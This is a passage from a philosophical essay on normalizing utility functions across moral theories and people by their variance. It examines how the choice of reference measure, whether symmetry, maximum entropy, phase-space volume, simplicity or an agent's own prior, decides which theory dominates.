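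Vallentyne accepts that the ranking is incomplete, which he thinks is unavoidable once we take tiny differences seriously, and that it violates continuity. Tickets 1 and 2 together are better than ticket 1 and worse than a certain win, but no ordinary probability p makes them exactly as good as a gamble that gives the certain win with probability p and ticket 1 otherwise, because zero is too low and any positive number is too high. He replies that continuity is less compelling than the judgment that more tickets are better. That may be right, but the traveller's utility for Bangkok came from this kind of indifference. Without continuity, nothing guarantees that a person's preferences have an ordinary numerical utility function to normalize.

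Using the weights to set a scale creates a further difficulty, because normalization divides by the standard deviation and can turn an infinitesimal into something enormous. Vallentyne stresses that standard theory makes only infinitesimal errors, which rarely matter in practice, but they can matter here. For the person who wants the number 7, the standard deviation is about 1/√α, so the normalized stakes are about √α, which is infinite. For someone who wants the number to be as large as possible, with utility n, the standard deviation is about α/√12, so the normalized gap between any two ordinary numbers is infinitesimal. In a choice between 7 and a billion, the first person prevails even with a credence of one in a trillion. Infinitesimals therefore avoid the division by zero but give unlimited influence to anyone with a sufficiently specific wish.

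### A cutoff that goes to infinity

The physicist E. T. Jaynes blamed such paradoxes on taking limits too early. Wenmackers quotes him as saying that "passage to a limit should always be the last operation, not the first". For normalization, this suggests computing the exchange rate on a bounded part of the space, where a uniform measure exists, and then taking the limit as that part grows.

Normalizing over the first n numbers and letting n grow sometimes works. Suppose one person wants the number 7 and another wants 8 or 9. Among the first n numbers, the two sets have weights 1/n and 2/n. The standard deviations of both people's utilities shrink towards zero, but their ratio converges to 1/√2, or about 0.71, however the numbers are ordered. Bartha defends the similar idea that two lottery tickets can be equally probable even though neither has a probability of its own.

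Other exchange rates do not converge as the cutoff M grows. Let x be uniform between −M and M. The mean of x is 0 and the mean of x² is M²/3, so the standard deviation of x is M/√3, or about 0.577M. The mean of x⁴ is M⁴/5, so the variance of x² is M⁴/5 − M⁴/9 = 4M⁴/45, and its standard deviation is about 0.298M². One unit of x therefore counts for as much as about 0.516M units of x², so the exchange rate grows in proportion to M.

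Suppose one person's utility is x and another's is −x², so the first wants x as large as possible and the second wants it to be 0. If they count equally, the best compromise maximizes x/(0.577M) − x²/(0.298M²), which gives x = 0.258M. The table shows this compromise for three cutoffs, along with the normalized stakes of a third person who only wants x to lie between 0 and 1, a region with weight 1/(2M).

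| M | Units of x² per unit of x | Best compromise | Stakes of the third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.8 | 12.9 | 10 |
| 500 | 258 | 129 | 32 |
| 5,000 | 2,582 | 1,291 | 100 |

As the cutoff rises, the compromise moves away from 0 without bound, and the person who wanted 0 loses more and more. Raising the cutoff only adds remote outcomes, which people may never be able to bring about, and leaves everyone's preferences and the outcomes near 0 unchanged.

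The same additions raise the third person's normalized stakes. Suppose we have 1 percent credence in this person's utility function and 99 percent in one that is 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise, whose normalized stakes are always 2. In a choice between x = 0.5 and x = −3, the second function determines the result as long as the third person's stakes are below 198, but they exceed 198 once M is above about 19,600. For any positive credence in the third person's function, a high enough cutoff makes that narrow preference determine the choice.

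A defender of equal say could accept some of this. Someone with a narrow preference has no stake in most decisions, so it seems fair for them to have more influence over the few that matter to them. The article describes theories as spending a budget, and this person has spent all of theirs on one small region. But this defence depends on a definite figure for how small the region is, and the cutoff method gives a smaller figure each time M increases.

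The shape of the cutoff matters as well as its size. Someone who wants x to be positive has stakes of 2 if the range runs from −M to M, and about 10 if it runs from −M to 99M. Both ranges expand to cover the whole line as M grows, but the stakes don't depend on M, so the two procedures converge to different answers.

Cosmologists have run into this when estimating how likely it is that the early universe went through inflation, a brief period of very rapid expansion. Wenmackers describes how Gibbons and Turok started from the same measure as Carroll and Tam, one whose total is infinite, but the two teams got different probabilities because they removed the infinity in different ways. Gibbons and Turok lumped together universes too flat for observers to distinguish from perfectly flat ones, and found that inflation was extremely unlikely. Carroll and Tam insisted that these nearly flat universes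 are physically meaningful, and concluded that almost all universes are nearly flat.

### Infinite variance

We could avoid cutoffs by replacing the uniform measure with weights that shrink as outcomes become more extreme. But if the weights shrink too slowly, a utility function can lose all its influence.

Let outcome n have weight 2⁻ⁿ and utility 2^(n/2), for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. The mean utility is the sum of the terms 2^(−n/2), which is about 2.41. The squared utility is 2ⁿ, so each outcome contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the mean of the square. With infinitely many outcomes, the variance is therefore infinite. If we include only the first N outcomes, the standard deviation is close to √(N − 5.8) for large N. As N grows, normalization flattens the utility function until the function has no effect on any decision, whatever our credence in it.

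If the weights are instead 2 × 3⁻ⁿ (2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on), the mean is about 1.78 and the mean of the square is 4, so the standard deviation is about 0.905. The step from outcome 1 to outcome 2, which had no influence under the first weights, now has normalized stakes of 0.65.

The first set of weights gives the kind of case that MacAskill and colleagues left out of their claim about unbounded theories. The voting argument in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* also gives no guidance when a theory's variance is infinite, because under it a method is fair only if the expected gain from a little extra credence is finite for every theory.

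Total utilitarianism can easily be such a theory. In the earlier comparison with average utilitarianism, the two views gave equal weight to an extra unit of wellbeing for everyone in a world of √E[N²] people, where N is the population. If the weight of a population is proportional to 1/N⁴, √E[N²] is about 1.2. In a world of eight billion, the extra unit then counts for about 6.5 billion times as much on the total view as on the average view. If the weight is proportional to 1/N³, E[N²] is infinite, and the total view has no influence. But if we keep these weights and exclude populations above 10¹⁰⁰, the two views give the extra unit equal weight at about 14 people, and the total view dominates again. Whether the total view determines nearly everything or nothing therefore depends on worlds with more than 10¹⁰⁰ people, which have almost no weight.

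Decision theorists have a remedy for some gambles whose expected value is undefined, but it doesn't work for infinite variance. In the Pasadena game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. These terms add up to about 0.69 in that order, but to about 1.04 if we take two positive terms for each negative one. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014) endorse 0.69 in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*. One way to get it is to replace gains and losses larger than a ceiling with zero, compute the expected value, and let the ceiling rise. This works because gains and losses largely cancel. Squared distances from the mean are never negative, so they can't cancel, and an infinite variance stays infinite however we arrange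 the terms.

Taking the ratio of two infinite variances before the limit again gives a result that can depend on the order in which we add outcomes, even though the measure is now countably additive and every outcome has positive weight. With the weights 2⁻ⁿ used earlier, let u be 2^(n/2) everywhere, and let v equal u on even-numbered outcomes and 0 on the others. Each outcome adds 1 to the mean square of u, and each even-numbered outcome adds 1 to that of v. The means stay finite, so the ratio of the variances tends to the reciprocal of the limiting frequency of even numbers. The exchange rate σᵤ/σᵥ is therefore √2 if we add outcomes in the usual order and √3 if we add two odd-numbered outcomes for each even one.

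### Would bounded utilities help?

If every utility function has a highest and a lowest possible value, infinite variance can't occur, because the standard deviation is never more than half the difference between those values. Some decision theorists argue that a rational person's utility function must be bounded for reasons that have nothing to do with normalization.

Baker considers requiring moral theories to have bounded utilities too, as a defence against fanaticism, and argues that this defence fails if a person has any credence in an unbounded theory. Total utilitarianism is unbounded because each additional happy person adds the same value, however many there are already. A capped version, on which further people add less and less, is a rival theory. One could reply that a moral theory's values are just the utilities it would be fitting for a person to have, and that rational utilities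 are bounded. Baker answers that someone uncertain about morality can't be certain of this either, since it seems permissible to value each extra happy day of life as much as the last.

Baker worries that an unbounded theory would dominate the unnormalized sum. After variance normalization, the same theory may instead disappear from the sum, in which case ruling it out in advance would only make its exclusion explicit. If such theories are capped, the scale depends on the cap chosen. With weights 2⁻ⁿ, capping the function 2^(n/2) at about a thousand gives it a standard deviation of 3.9, while capping it at about 10¹⁵ raises this to 9.8.

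Bounding the utility functions does not solve the problems of a rising cutoff either. The person who wants x to lie between 0 and 1 has a utility function with only two values, yet their normalized stakes still grow without limit as the cutoff rises. Scaling bounded functions by their range requires no measure, but it is the rule under which Sophie should not lie to the murderer.

Equal say can fail even for a bounded utility function whose standard deviation converges. Take x/(1 + |x|), which rises from near −1 to near 1 as x goes from far left to far right. With x uniform between −M and M, its standard deviation approaches 1 as M grows, because nearly all the probability lies where the function is close to −1 or 1. Now add 50 to the function whenever x lies between 0 and 1. It is still bounded, and its standard deviation still approaches 1 because the probability of that region shrinks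 to zero. A theory with this utility function has normalized stakes of about 50 in whether x lands in the region, and adding 5,000 instead would raise those stakes to about 5,000. In this limit, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't restrict the utilities a theory assigns within any bounded region, although it was meant to stop theories from gaining influence by multiplying their numbers.

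## Whether symmetry, entropy or simplicity picks out a measure

On an infinite space, small differences between measures can decide whether a theory dominates or loses its influence, so it matters whether there is a principled way to choose a measure. MacAskill lists four candidates but doesn't choose among them. The first is a uniform measure over phase space, which is roughly all possible positions and velocities of every particle. The second gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions in some fixed language. The third follows the principle of maximum entropy, a generalization of the principle of indifference. The fourth is a person's own prior probabilities, which vary between people and so raise separate questions.

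The other three are meant to be objective, as are two more methods that physicists and statisticians have developed, one based on symmetry and one on statistical models. To set the scale of utilities, a method has to supply exactly one set of weights, and they have to add up to 1. It has to work for outcomes that people merely value, where there is no random procedure or data. It should also give the same answer whether we describe a cube by its side length or its volume.

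### Straws, darts and spinners

The best-known attempt to derive a measure from symmetry is *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes 1973), which defends 1/2 as the answer to Bertrand's question about a random chord. Jaynes argues that because the question doesn't specify the circle's size, its position or which way the observer faces, the answer, if there is one, can't depend on any of these. He thinks we should be indifferent between problems, assigning the same probabilities whenever we have the same information. He considers indifference between events dangerous because our intuitions about which events are equally likely are unreliable.

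Take a circle of radius 1, and let G(d) be the chance that a chord passes within distance d of the centre. Now draw a smaller circle of radius a around the same centre. Of the chords that cross the small circle, a share G(ad)/G(a) pass within ad of the centre. If size makes no difference, this share has to equal G(d), so

G(ad) = G(a) × G(d).

The solutions are G(d) = dᵏ for positive k, the earlier family in which dᵏ is uniform. Picking two random endpoints doesn't belong to this family. If the endpoints are uniform on the large circle, 33 percent of the chords are longer than the side of its inscribed equilateral triangle. Inside a circle half as wide, about 48 percent of the chord segments are longer than the side of that circle's inscribed equilateral triangle.

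The requirement that the circle's position not matter determines k. Suppose we move the circle sideways by b. A straw at distance d from the old centre, in a direction at angle θ to the move, is |d − b cos θ| from the new one. For a given direction, the density of d is proportional to d^(k−1). This density must be the same at both distances for every b, so it must be constant. Therefore k = 1 and the answer is 1/2.

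Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The lengths of the 128 resulting chords closely matched the prediction. Jaynes argued that straws falling with any other distribution would give different results on different circles, and that someone who can't reliably hit a circle surely lacks the skill to produce those differences.

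His strongest evidence comes from physics. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell predicted the viscosity of gases by deciding which arrangements of molecules were equally possible, with no data on how often any of them occurred. His prediction about the effect of density seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it. A principle with that record should not be rejected outright, even if it sometimes leads to paradoxes.

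Shackel accepts the calculation but denies that it answers Bertrand's question. When a straw falls across two circles, the chord it marks in one determines the chord in the other, because both lie on the same line. Jaynes needs this link to compare the circles, but nothing in Bertrand's question requires it. Jaynes has therefore found the right measure for random lines in a plane, which is a narrower problem.

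Alon Drory's objection in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* is more damaging, because it grants Jaynes the same three symmetries and derives the other two answers from them. Suppose we mount each straw on a dart so that it can turn freely, throw the dart at the circle, and turn the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If the circle moves a little, the dart stays where it is and we have to turn the straw again, which changes the chord. In Jaynes's version, the straw stays where it is and the midpoint changes. The circle's position makes no difference to Drory's procedure only if the dart is equally likely to land in any two regions of equal area, which gives the answer 1/4.

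To get 1/3, we stand at the centre of the circle, spin a needle, and walk in the direction it points until we reach the edge. We spin the needle again there to get the direction of the chord. Only the angles matter, so size and position don't affect the result. Nothing specifies which way we face during either spin, so both angles are uniform. Drory also tested a variant in which he balanced a pointed stick on the edge of the circle and let it fall. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts and marked a long chord in 123 of those, or 33.9 percent.

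Drory concludes that once we know how someone selects the chords, symmetry arguments can give a distribution that would be hard to guess, but they can't tell us which selection procedure to assume. A reference measure doesn't describe any procedure, so a symmetry argument for one lacks the information that made Jaynes's argument work.

Jaynes admits that he doesn't know how to apply the method to a puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A glass holds water and wine, and at least half of it is wine. If the share of wine is uniformly distributed, there is a 1/2 probability that at least three quarters is wine. If the ratio of water to wine is uniformly distributed instead, the probability is 1/3. Jaynes suspects that the puzzle leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could have all the required symmetries. The problem of choosing a measure over every conceivable option leaves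 far more unspecified than this puzzle does.

### When a group of symmetries is enough

Mathematicians know a good deal about when symmetries determine a measure. The symmetries of a space form a group, a collection of transformations in which we can undo any transformation and combine any two. A group acts transitively if it can carry every outcome to every other one. It is compact, roughly, if its transformations can't grow without limit. The rotations of a wheel form a compact group because a full turn brings the wheel back to its start, while shifts along an endless line don't because they can be arbitrarily long.

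If a compact group acts transitively on a space, exactly one probability measure stays the same under all the group's transformations. It comes from the Haar measure, which assigns sizes to sets of transformations. Suppose several people are choosing a point on a perfectly smooth globe. Rotations can carry any point to any other, and the only probability measure they leave unchanged gives equal weight to equal areas. As long as we keep the same rotations, symmetry picks out this measure without any data, however we label the points.

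Equal weights on a finite list are a special case in which the group consists of all reorderings of the list. But rotating a circle can't turn a short chord into a long one, so rotations don't act transitively on chords, and Bertrand's question can have any answer from 0 to 1 if rotation is the only symmetry we require.

Groups that aren't compact often lead to improper measures, whose total is infinite. Sliding along a line preserves length, and the whole line has infinite length. Multiplying positive numbers by a constant preserves the logarithm of the ratio between an interval's endpoints, so the intervals from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8 have equal weight, and there are infinitely many such intervals. Jaynes's measure on lines in the plane is also improper. It gives a probability for chords only because the lines that cross a given circle have a finite total weight.

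The measure that rescaling preserves is still attractive for the cubes because it removes the conflict between side length, face area and volume. It is uniform in the logarithm of the side, and the logarithms of face area and volume are two and three times that logarithm, plus a constant for area if all six faces are counted, so it is uniform in those as well. But its total is infinite, because cubes with sides from 1/2 to 1 centimetre have the same weight as those from 1/4 to 1/2, from 1/8 to 1/4, and so on.

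We could exclude cubes below some minimum size and see what happens as we lower that minimum. In the table, the exchange rate and the best side are for the two people from earlier, one who wants a wide cube and one who wants to save material. The last column gives the normalized stakes of a third person, who only wants the side to be more than half a centimetre.

| Smallest side (cm) | Exchange rate σᵤ/σᵥ | Best side (cm) | Stakes of the third person |
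|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.42 | 0.485 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 1.54 | 0.466 | 3.3 |
| 0.000001 | 1.64 | 0.451 | 4.6 |

As the minimum falls towards zero, the exchange rate approaches √3 (about 1.73) and the best side approaches 0.439 centimetres, so the improper measure gives a definite answer for these two people. But the third person's stakes grow without limit, because the cubes they care about make up a shrinking share of the total. Someone who values every doubling of the side equally has the opposite problem and loses all influence, because their standard deviation grows without limit.

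The answer also depends on what we rescale. Suppose the cubes ship in boxes with a centimetre of padding on every side, and we describe each cube by its box's width, L + 2. Rescaling that width preserves a different measure, under which the best side is 0.561 centimetres. Physical size has a natural zero, which is a reason to prefer rescaling the cube itself, but few conceivable options have anything like a natural zero.

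Every distribution that is uniform in some parameter is also the invariant measure of some compact group. We can label the outcomes by that parameter, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and then shift all the labels by the same amount, moving any that pass 1 back to the start. If we treat 0 and 1 as the same point, these shifts form a compact group that can carry any label to any other, and the only probability measure they all preserve is the original distribution. The choice of group is therefore as arbitrary as the choice of parameter, unless we have a reason to think that the group's transformations leave something important unchanged.

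Jaynes's argument requires the measure to stay the same under a transformation because the transformed problem looks the same to another observer. But doubling the size of every cube changes what each of the two people choosing a cube gets, so they no longer face the same problem. The only transformation that preserves both their utilities is the one that does nothing, so we can use symmetry only if we ignore the utilities and look at the outcomes alone. The globe then has one obvious group of symmetries, the cubes have several candidate groups, and nobody has proposed a group for the set of all conceivable options.

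### Equal weight for equally detectable differences

The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys found a rule that gives the same distribution whichever smooth parameter we start from. It requires a statistical model, which specifies, for each value θ of an unknown quantity, the probability p(x | θ) of each possible observation x. The Fisher information

I(θ) = E[(d log p(x | θ)/dθ)²]

measures how sharply the observations respond to a small change in θ, with the average taken over the observations that θ makes likely. The Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to √I(θ).

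The choice of parameter doesn't matter. By the chain rule, replacing θ with another parameter φ changes the information to I(θ)(dθ/dφ)², so its square root gains the factor |dθ/dφ|, the same factor that appears in the change-of-variables formula. Two people who share a model therefore arrive at the same distribution, even if one starts from the side of a cube and the other from its volume.

But a different model can lead to a different distribution. Suppose we measure cubes with a ruler whose typical error is the same for every length. The information about L is then constant, so the Jeffreys prior makes side length uniform. If we instead weigh the cubes on scales whose typical error is the same for every weight, the prior makes volume uniform. The best side is 0.572 centimetres with the ruler and 0.705 with the scales, the same values we got by choosing the parameter directly.

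The Jeffreys prior can depend even on how we plan to collect data. Let p be the chance that a coin lands heads. If we plan a fixed number of flips, the prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which has a finite integral. If we plan to flip until the first head appears, it is proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), whose integral diverges near p = 0.

One can defend the rule as giving equal weight to equally detectable differences. That makes some sense when the people involved perceive the outcomes themselves. Human vision responds roughly to ratios of brightness, which might be a reason to treat doublings of brightness as equal for the flatmates. It is less clear why a difference should count for more because someone can detect it. People can care about things that nobody will ever observe, and a theory of population ethics ranks populations without any instrument for measuring them. The rule also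 needs a model, so it can't be applied when there are only outcomes and values.

### Maximum entropy

Maximum entropy starts from what we know about a quantity, which can be much less than a full statistical model. The entropy of the weights p₁, …, pₙ is

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

The entropy of a set of weights is zero if one outcome has all the weight, and highest if all outcomes have the same weight. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the weights with the highest entropy among those that fit our information, so that we assume as little as possible beyond it.

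*Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) gives the example of an impurity atom that can occupy any of n sites in a crystal. Experiments show that the atom is moderately more likely to occupy some sites than others, with an average of 0.3 for cos(kx), where x is the site's position. Among the weights that give this average, those with the highest entropy are proportional to e^(0.63 cos(kx)). They favour some sites over others only as much as the average requires.

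Jaynes also connects the principle to frequencies. If an experiment is repeated many times, almost all the possible sequences of results that fit the known averages have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy weights, and this majority grows with the number of repetitions. This is a strong argument for using the principle on a finite list, but it relies on counting every sequence once, which assumes that the results on the list have equal weight to begin with. If we have no information, the principle gives equal weights, and the bystander at the railway switch still has to know how many options there are.

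On a continuum, the obvious step is to replace the sum with an integral, −∫ f log f, where f is a density. Without constraints, this is highest when f is constant, which means uniform in side length if we integrate over side length and uniform in volume if we integrate over volume. Jaynes says plainly that the results change with the parameter and that "a further principle is needed". The standard repair is to introduce a background density m and maximize

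−∫ f log(f/m).

The value no longer depends on the parameter, because f and m change by the same factor, which cancels. But the expression is never positive and is zero only when f equals m, so maximizing it without constraints just gives the background measure we put in. Jaynes proposes to find m through transformation groups, but we must still decide which symmetries to require.

Constraints can make the choice of background matter less. Suppose we require the average side of a cube to be half a centimetre. If the background is uniform in side length, the average is already half a centimetre, so the best side remains 0.572 centimetres. If the background is uniform in volume, the constraint makes the density proportional to L²e^(−5.07L), and the best side falls from 0.705 to 0.584 centimetres. The constraint removes about nine tenths of the difference between the two best sides, but the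 two backgrounds still give different answers about whether the largest cube is better than none.

We could learn the average side length of a real factory's cubes by measuring some of them, but a reference measure has no average to discover. If we stipulated one, we'd be choosing the measure ourselves, one constraint at a time. Jaynes thought the problem was unsettled even for ordinary probabilities, where data are often available. In *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), a chapter of his posthumous textbook, he calls turning prior information into a unique prior the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

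### The volume of physical possibilities

Physics uses volume in phase space as a background measure, where each point gives the position and momentum (mass times velocity) of every particle in a system. The physicist J. Willard Gibbs obtained one of the central distributions of statistical mechanics by maximizing entropy relative to this measure while holding the average energy fixed.

A theorem of classical mechanics supports this use of volume. As the states in any set evolve under the equations of motion, the set may change shape but its volume stays the same, so states that make up one percent of the volume now will still make up one percent in an hour. No other candidate so far has had such direct support from the laws of nature, and the theorem doesn't depend on anyone's preferred way of describing outcomes.

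The total volume is infinite, however, because momentum has no upper limit and space may not have one either. We can confine the particles to a box and set a maximum energy, but the measure then depends heavily on that maximum. For a simple gas of N particles, the volume below energy E is proportional to E^(3N/2). With 10²³ particles, about as many as there are molecules in five grams of air, raising the maximum by one percent multiplies the volume by a number with more than 10²⁰ digits, so practically all the weight lies just below whatever maximum we choose.

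The theorem doesn't single out one measure either. The energy of an isolated system never changes, so if we multiply the density at each point by any function of its energy, the equations of motion preserve the new measure too. We could give high-energy states very little weight, which would remove the need for a maximum energy, but we would have to decide how quickly the weights fall as energy increases.

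The more serious difficulty is that the things people value take up almost none of the phase-space volume. When a 200-gram cup of coffee at 60 degrees Celsius cools in a large room at 20 degrees, the total entropy of the coffee and the room rises by about 7 joules per kelvin. In statistical mechanics, an entropy rise of S multiplies the volume by e^(S/k), where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The states with hot coffee therefore have about 10^(−2 × 10²³) times the volume of those where the same heat has spread through the room.

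Small weights do harm only when they differ greatly in size. Suppose there are two such cups, and call the weight of the states in which a given cup is hot p. One person wants only the first cup to be hot, and another wants only that both be hot, which has a weight of roughly p². By the formula for normalized stakes, the first person's stakes are about 1/√p and the second person's are about 1/p. The second person's stakes are larger by a factor of about 10^(10²³), so they would prevail even with a credence of one in a trillion trillion. Variance normalization was meant to prevent that kind of dominance, but here it favors whoever wants the more improbable arrangement of matter.

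A defender could avoid the absurd numbers by giving equal weight to each large-scale description, of rooms and cups rather than molecules, but this requires a list of descriptions, and the laws of motion don't supply one. Phase space also leaves out much of what moral theories evaluate. In MacAskill's framework, an option can include the agent's intention and motive as well as the physical outcome. And if the measure has to cover all conceivable options, some of them will involve different particles or laws, which the phase space of our world doesn't include.

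### Short descriptions

Simplicity, the remaining objective candidate, applies to any outcome we can describe. The Kolmogorov complexity of an outcome, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a description of it on a given universal computer, which is one that can run any program. We can give the outcome a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each additional bit halves the weight.

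These weights have a finite total, even with infinitely many outcomes. If we feed the computer a program one bit at a time by flipping a coin, the chance of producing a particular program of K bits is 2⁻ᴷ. As long as no complete program is the beginning of another, at most one can come up, so the chances can't add up to more than 1. We therefore need no cutoff, and every outcome with a finite description has a positive weight. On a continuum, only countably many outcomes have finite descriptions, though they include every outcome a person could specify exactly.

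The measure depends on the computer, but only up to a constant factor. If each of two computers can simulate the other by running a translation program of c bits, the complexity of an outcome differs between them by at most c bits, and its weight by at most a factor of C = 2ᶜ.

This also limits how much the exchange rate can differ. Let μ and ν be the two measures, and let m be the mean of u under ν. The variance of u under μ is no greater than the average squared distance from m under μ, because the mean under μ minimizes this average. That average is at most C times the variance of u under ν. The same holds with the measures swapped, and for v as well as u. Each standard deviation therefore differs by at most a factor of √C, and the exchange rate σᵤ/σᵥ by at most a factor of C. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 multiplies the limits for u and v by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the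 limit on the exchange rate.

This bound is the best general guarantee that any of the candidates offers, because it is the same for every pair of utility functions with finite variance. When the choice of a uniform parameter was open, two people who cared about independent features could end up with any exchange rate. The bound also covers redescription. If a program of c bits can translate old labels into new ones and another of c bits can translate them back, relabelling the outcomes changes the exchange rate by at most a factor of 2ᶜ.

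But 2ᶜ is very large for any realistic translation program. With 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, the bound is about 10³⁰. The full range isn't always attainable, but large effects are easy to construct. If someone wants only one outcome, and its shortest description is 100 bits long, their normalized stakes are about 10¹⁵. A new computer could print this outcome whenever the program begins with a 1, and otherwise treat the rest of the program as the old computer would. The outcome would then have about half the weight or more, and this person's stakes would fall to around 2.

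One can object that nobody would use such a computer, and ordinary programming languages would probably agree much better. When people use simplicity to make predictions, the difference between two computers is a fixed factor that enough observations will outweigh. A reference measure makes no predictions, so observations can't correct it, and the factor remains in the exchange rate permanently.

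It is also unclear why an outcome should count for more because its description is shorter. A simplicity measure gives a world with exactly a trillion people far more weight than one with 738,205,117,942, because "a trillion" is shorter to specify. No serious theory of population ethics gives round numbers special importance. Some enormous populations also get relatively large weights, because they are very easy to describe.

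We can specify a population of N = 2ᵐ by specifying m and adding a short instruction to raise 2 to that power. This takes no more than about 2 log₂ m bits plus a constant, so the weight of N is at least some constant divided by m². Its contribution to the average population is its weight times 2ᵐ, which grows without limit as m increases. The average population is therefore infinite, so total utilitarianism has no finite mean to normalize around.

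De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that the problem affects far more than total utilitarianism. In the proof, an agent faces an unknown environment that takes a whole number as input and returns another. The agent gives positive probability to every computable environment that fits its observations, and these probabilities don't shrink faster than every computable function. The agent's utility depends on the number returned. If the utility function is computable, expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded.

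The argument uses a function B that grows faster than any computable function. For a fixed input, B(x) is the largest number that any of the first x programs returns, ignoring those that run forever. For each x, de Blanc constructs an environment with a utility of at least B(x). The environment's probability falls only at a computable rate as x grows, so utility times probability is at least 1 for infinitely many of these environments. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

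By the same reasoning, if outcomes are weighted by simplicity, even a theory whose values grow as slowly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the population has no finite mean, and hence no finite variance. Variance normalization with a measure based on description length therefore fails for every unbounded theory whose values a computer could calculate.

A second proof by de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that keep acting and observing. The paper also lists ways to avoid the result. One is to consider fewer hypotheses. For a reference measure, that would mean giving some describable outcomes no weight, and someone would have to choose which. Another is to use an uncomputable utility function. For example, if the utility of an outcome is its Kolmogorov complexity, expected utility is finite even though utility is unbounded,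 but no familiar moral theory assigns utilities this way. The simplest is to require bounded utilities, but the scale then depends on the bound.

A more recent proposal keeps utilities unbounded but changes the number system. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes, to give precise values to many gambles whose expected value is ordinarily just infinite. For example, a chance p of playing the St Petersburg game, a coin-flipping gamble with an infinite expected payoff, is worth p times as much as playing it for certain, whereas standard theory can't distinguish the two. This improves comparisons between gambles but leaves a problem for normalization, which divides utilities by their standard deviation. If total utilitarianism has an infinite standard deviation, the normalized value of saving a billion lives is infinitesimal.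 A bounded theory with a credence of one in a trillion could then make preventing a lie outweigh saving those lives.

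## Taking the reference measure from an agent's beliefs or behaviour

No objective method supplies one set of weights that sum to 1 and cover everything people value. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord drop uniform weights and take the reference measure from the decision-maker's own beliefs.

### The fundamental prior

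Options are propositions, such as "I tell the truth", so a person's degrees of belief already give them weights. Using the person's current degrees of belief would be simplest, but these change whenever the person learns something or makes a decision.

Suppose a veterinary student has 80 percent credence in utilitarianism and 20 percent in a theory on which harming animals is wrong and nothing else matters. The student expects 2 percent of their options to involve harming an animal. By the formula for normalized stakes, the animal theory then rates harming an animal as 1/√(0.02 × 0.98), or about 7.1 units, worse than not harming one. If a harmful experiment would raise utilitarian value by one standard deviation, the student should refuse to do it, because 0.2 × 7.1 is more than 0.8 × 1. Years later, as a researcher, the same person expects half their options to harm animals. The difference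 falls to 2 units, and 0.2 × 2 is less than 0.8. If the utilitarian scale hasn't changed, they should now do the experiment, even though nothing they have learned bears on whether harming animals is wrong.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that using current credences also causes problems when people plan ahead. The student could foresee the change and sign a binding promise never to run such experiments, knowing they would later regret the promise. In the extreme case, a person who is certain what they will do puts all the weight on one option, so every theory's variance is zero.

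They propose using the fundamental prior, the credences a person starts with before any evidence, which later learning can't change. Subjective Bayesians allow any consistent starting credences, so for them the reference measure is "simply a brute psychological fact". Objective Bayesians think rationality restricts the starting credences or even fixes them completely. The article doesn't choose between these views.

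It also leaves some doubt about whether the prior should be over the options a person will take or the options that will be available. A person can nearly always lie, but may expect to do so only one time in a hundred. If an option's weight is the chance that the person will take it, lies have a weight of 1 percent, and a theory that cares only about lying has normalized stakes of about 10. If the weight is the chance that the option will be available, and each decision is between a lie and the truth, lies have a weight of one half and the stakes are 2. Availability seems the better reading, because on the other one people's belief in honesty would count for more if they expected to be more honest.

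### Narrow and broad accounts

The article also uses availability to define its broad account, which averages a theory's variance over every set of options the person might face, weighted by the prior probability of facing each set. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this to pooling all conceivable options, because many theories value an option differently depending on the alternatives. For example, rescuing one child may be admirable if the only alternative is to do nothing, but wrong if rescuing two would be just as easy.

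A narrow account uses only the available options, which produces the cycle described earlier, where B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. The table assigns numerical values to the three theories in that example.

| | Credence 0.4 | Credence 0.3 | Credence 0.3 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

If these are the only options that ever come up and they have equal weight, all three theories have the same variance. A broad account then ranks C above B and B above A, whichever of them are available. A narrow account gives the same ranking when all three are available. But when only A and C are, it rescales each theory's gap between them to the same size. The larger gap in the theory that prefers C then no longer counts, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Removing B, which the person wasn't going to choose anyway, changes the choice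 from C to A.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour the narrow account. They accept that it has this defect but aren't sure how serious it is. One worry is that someone with cyclical preferences would pay for a series of swaps that leads back to the starting point. MacAskill and colleagues reply that recent work shows such people need not be exploitable in this way. Voters in an election can also exploit the defect by misreporting their preferences, but this worry doesn't apply to moral theories, which don't report preferences strategically.

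Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer the complaint that nobody could apply the broad account by saying that they are describing which choice is correct, not how to find it. This distinction is reasonable, but the account still needs the prior to have definite content, whether or not anyone can discover it.

### The voting-power theorem

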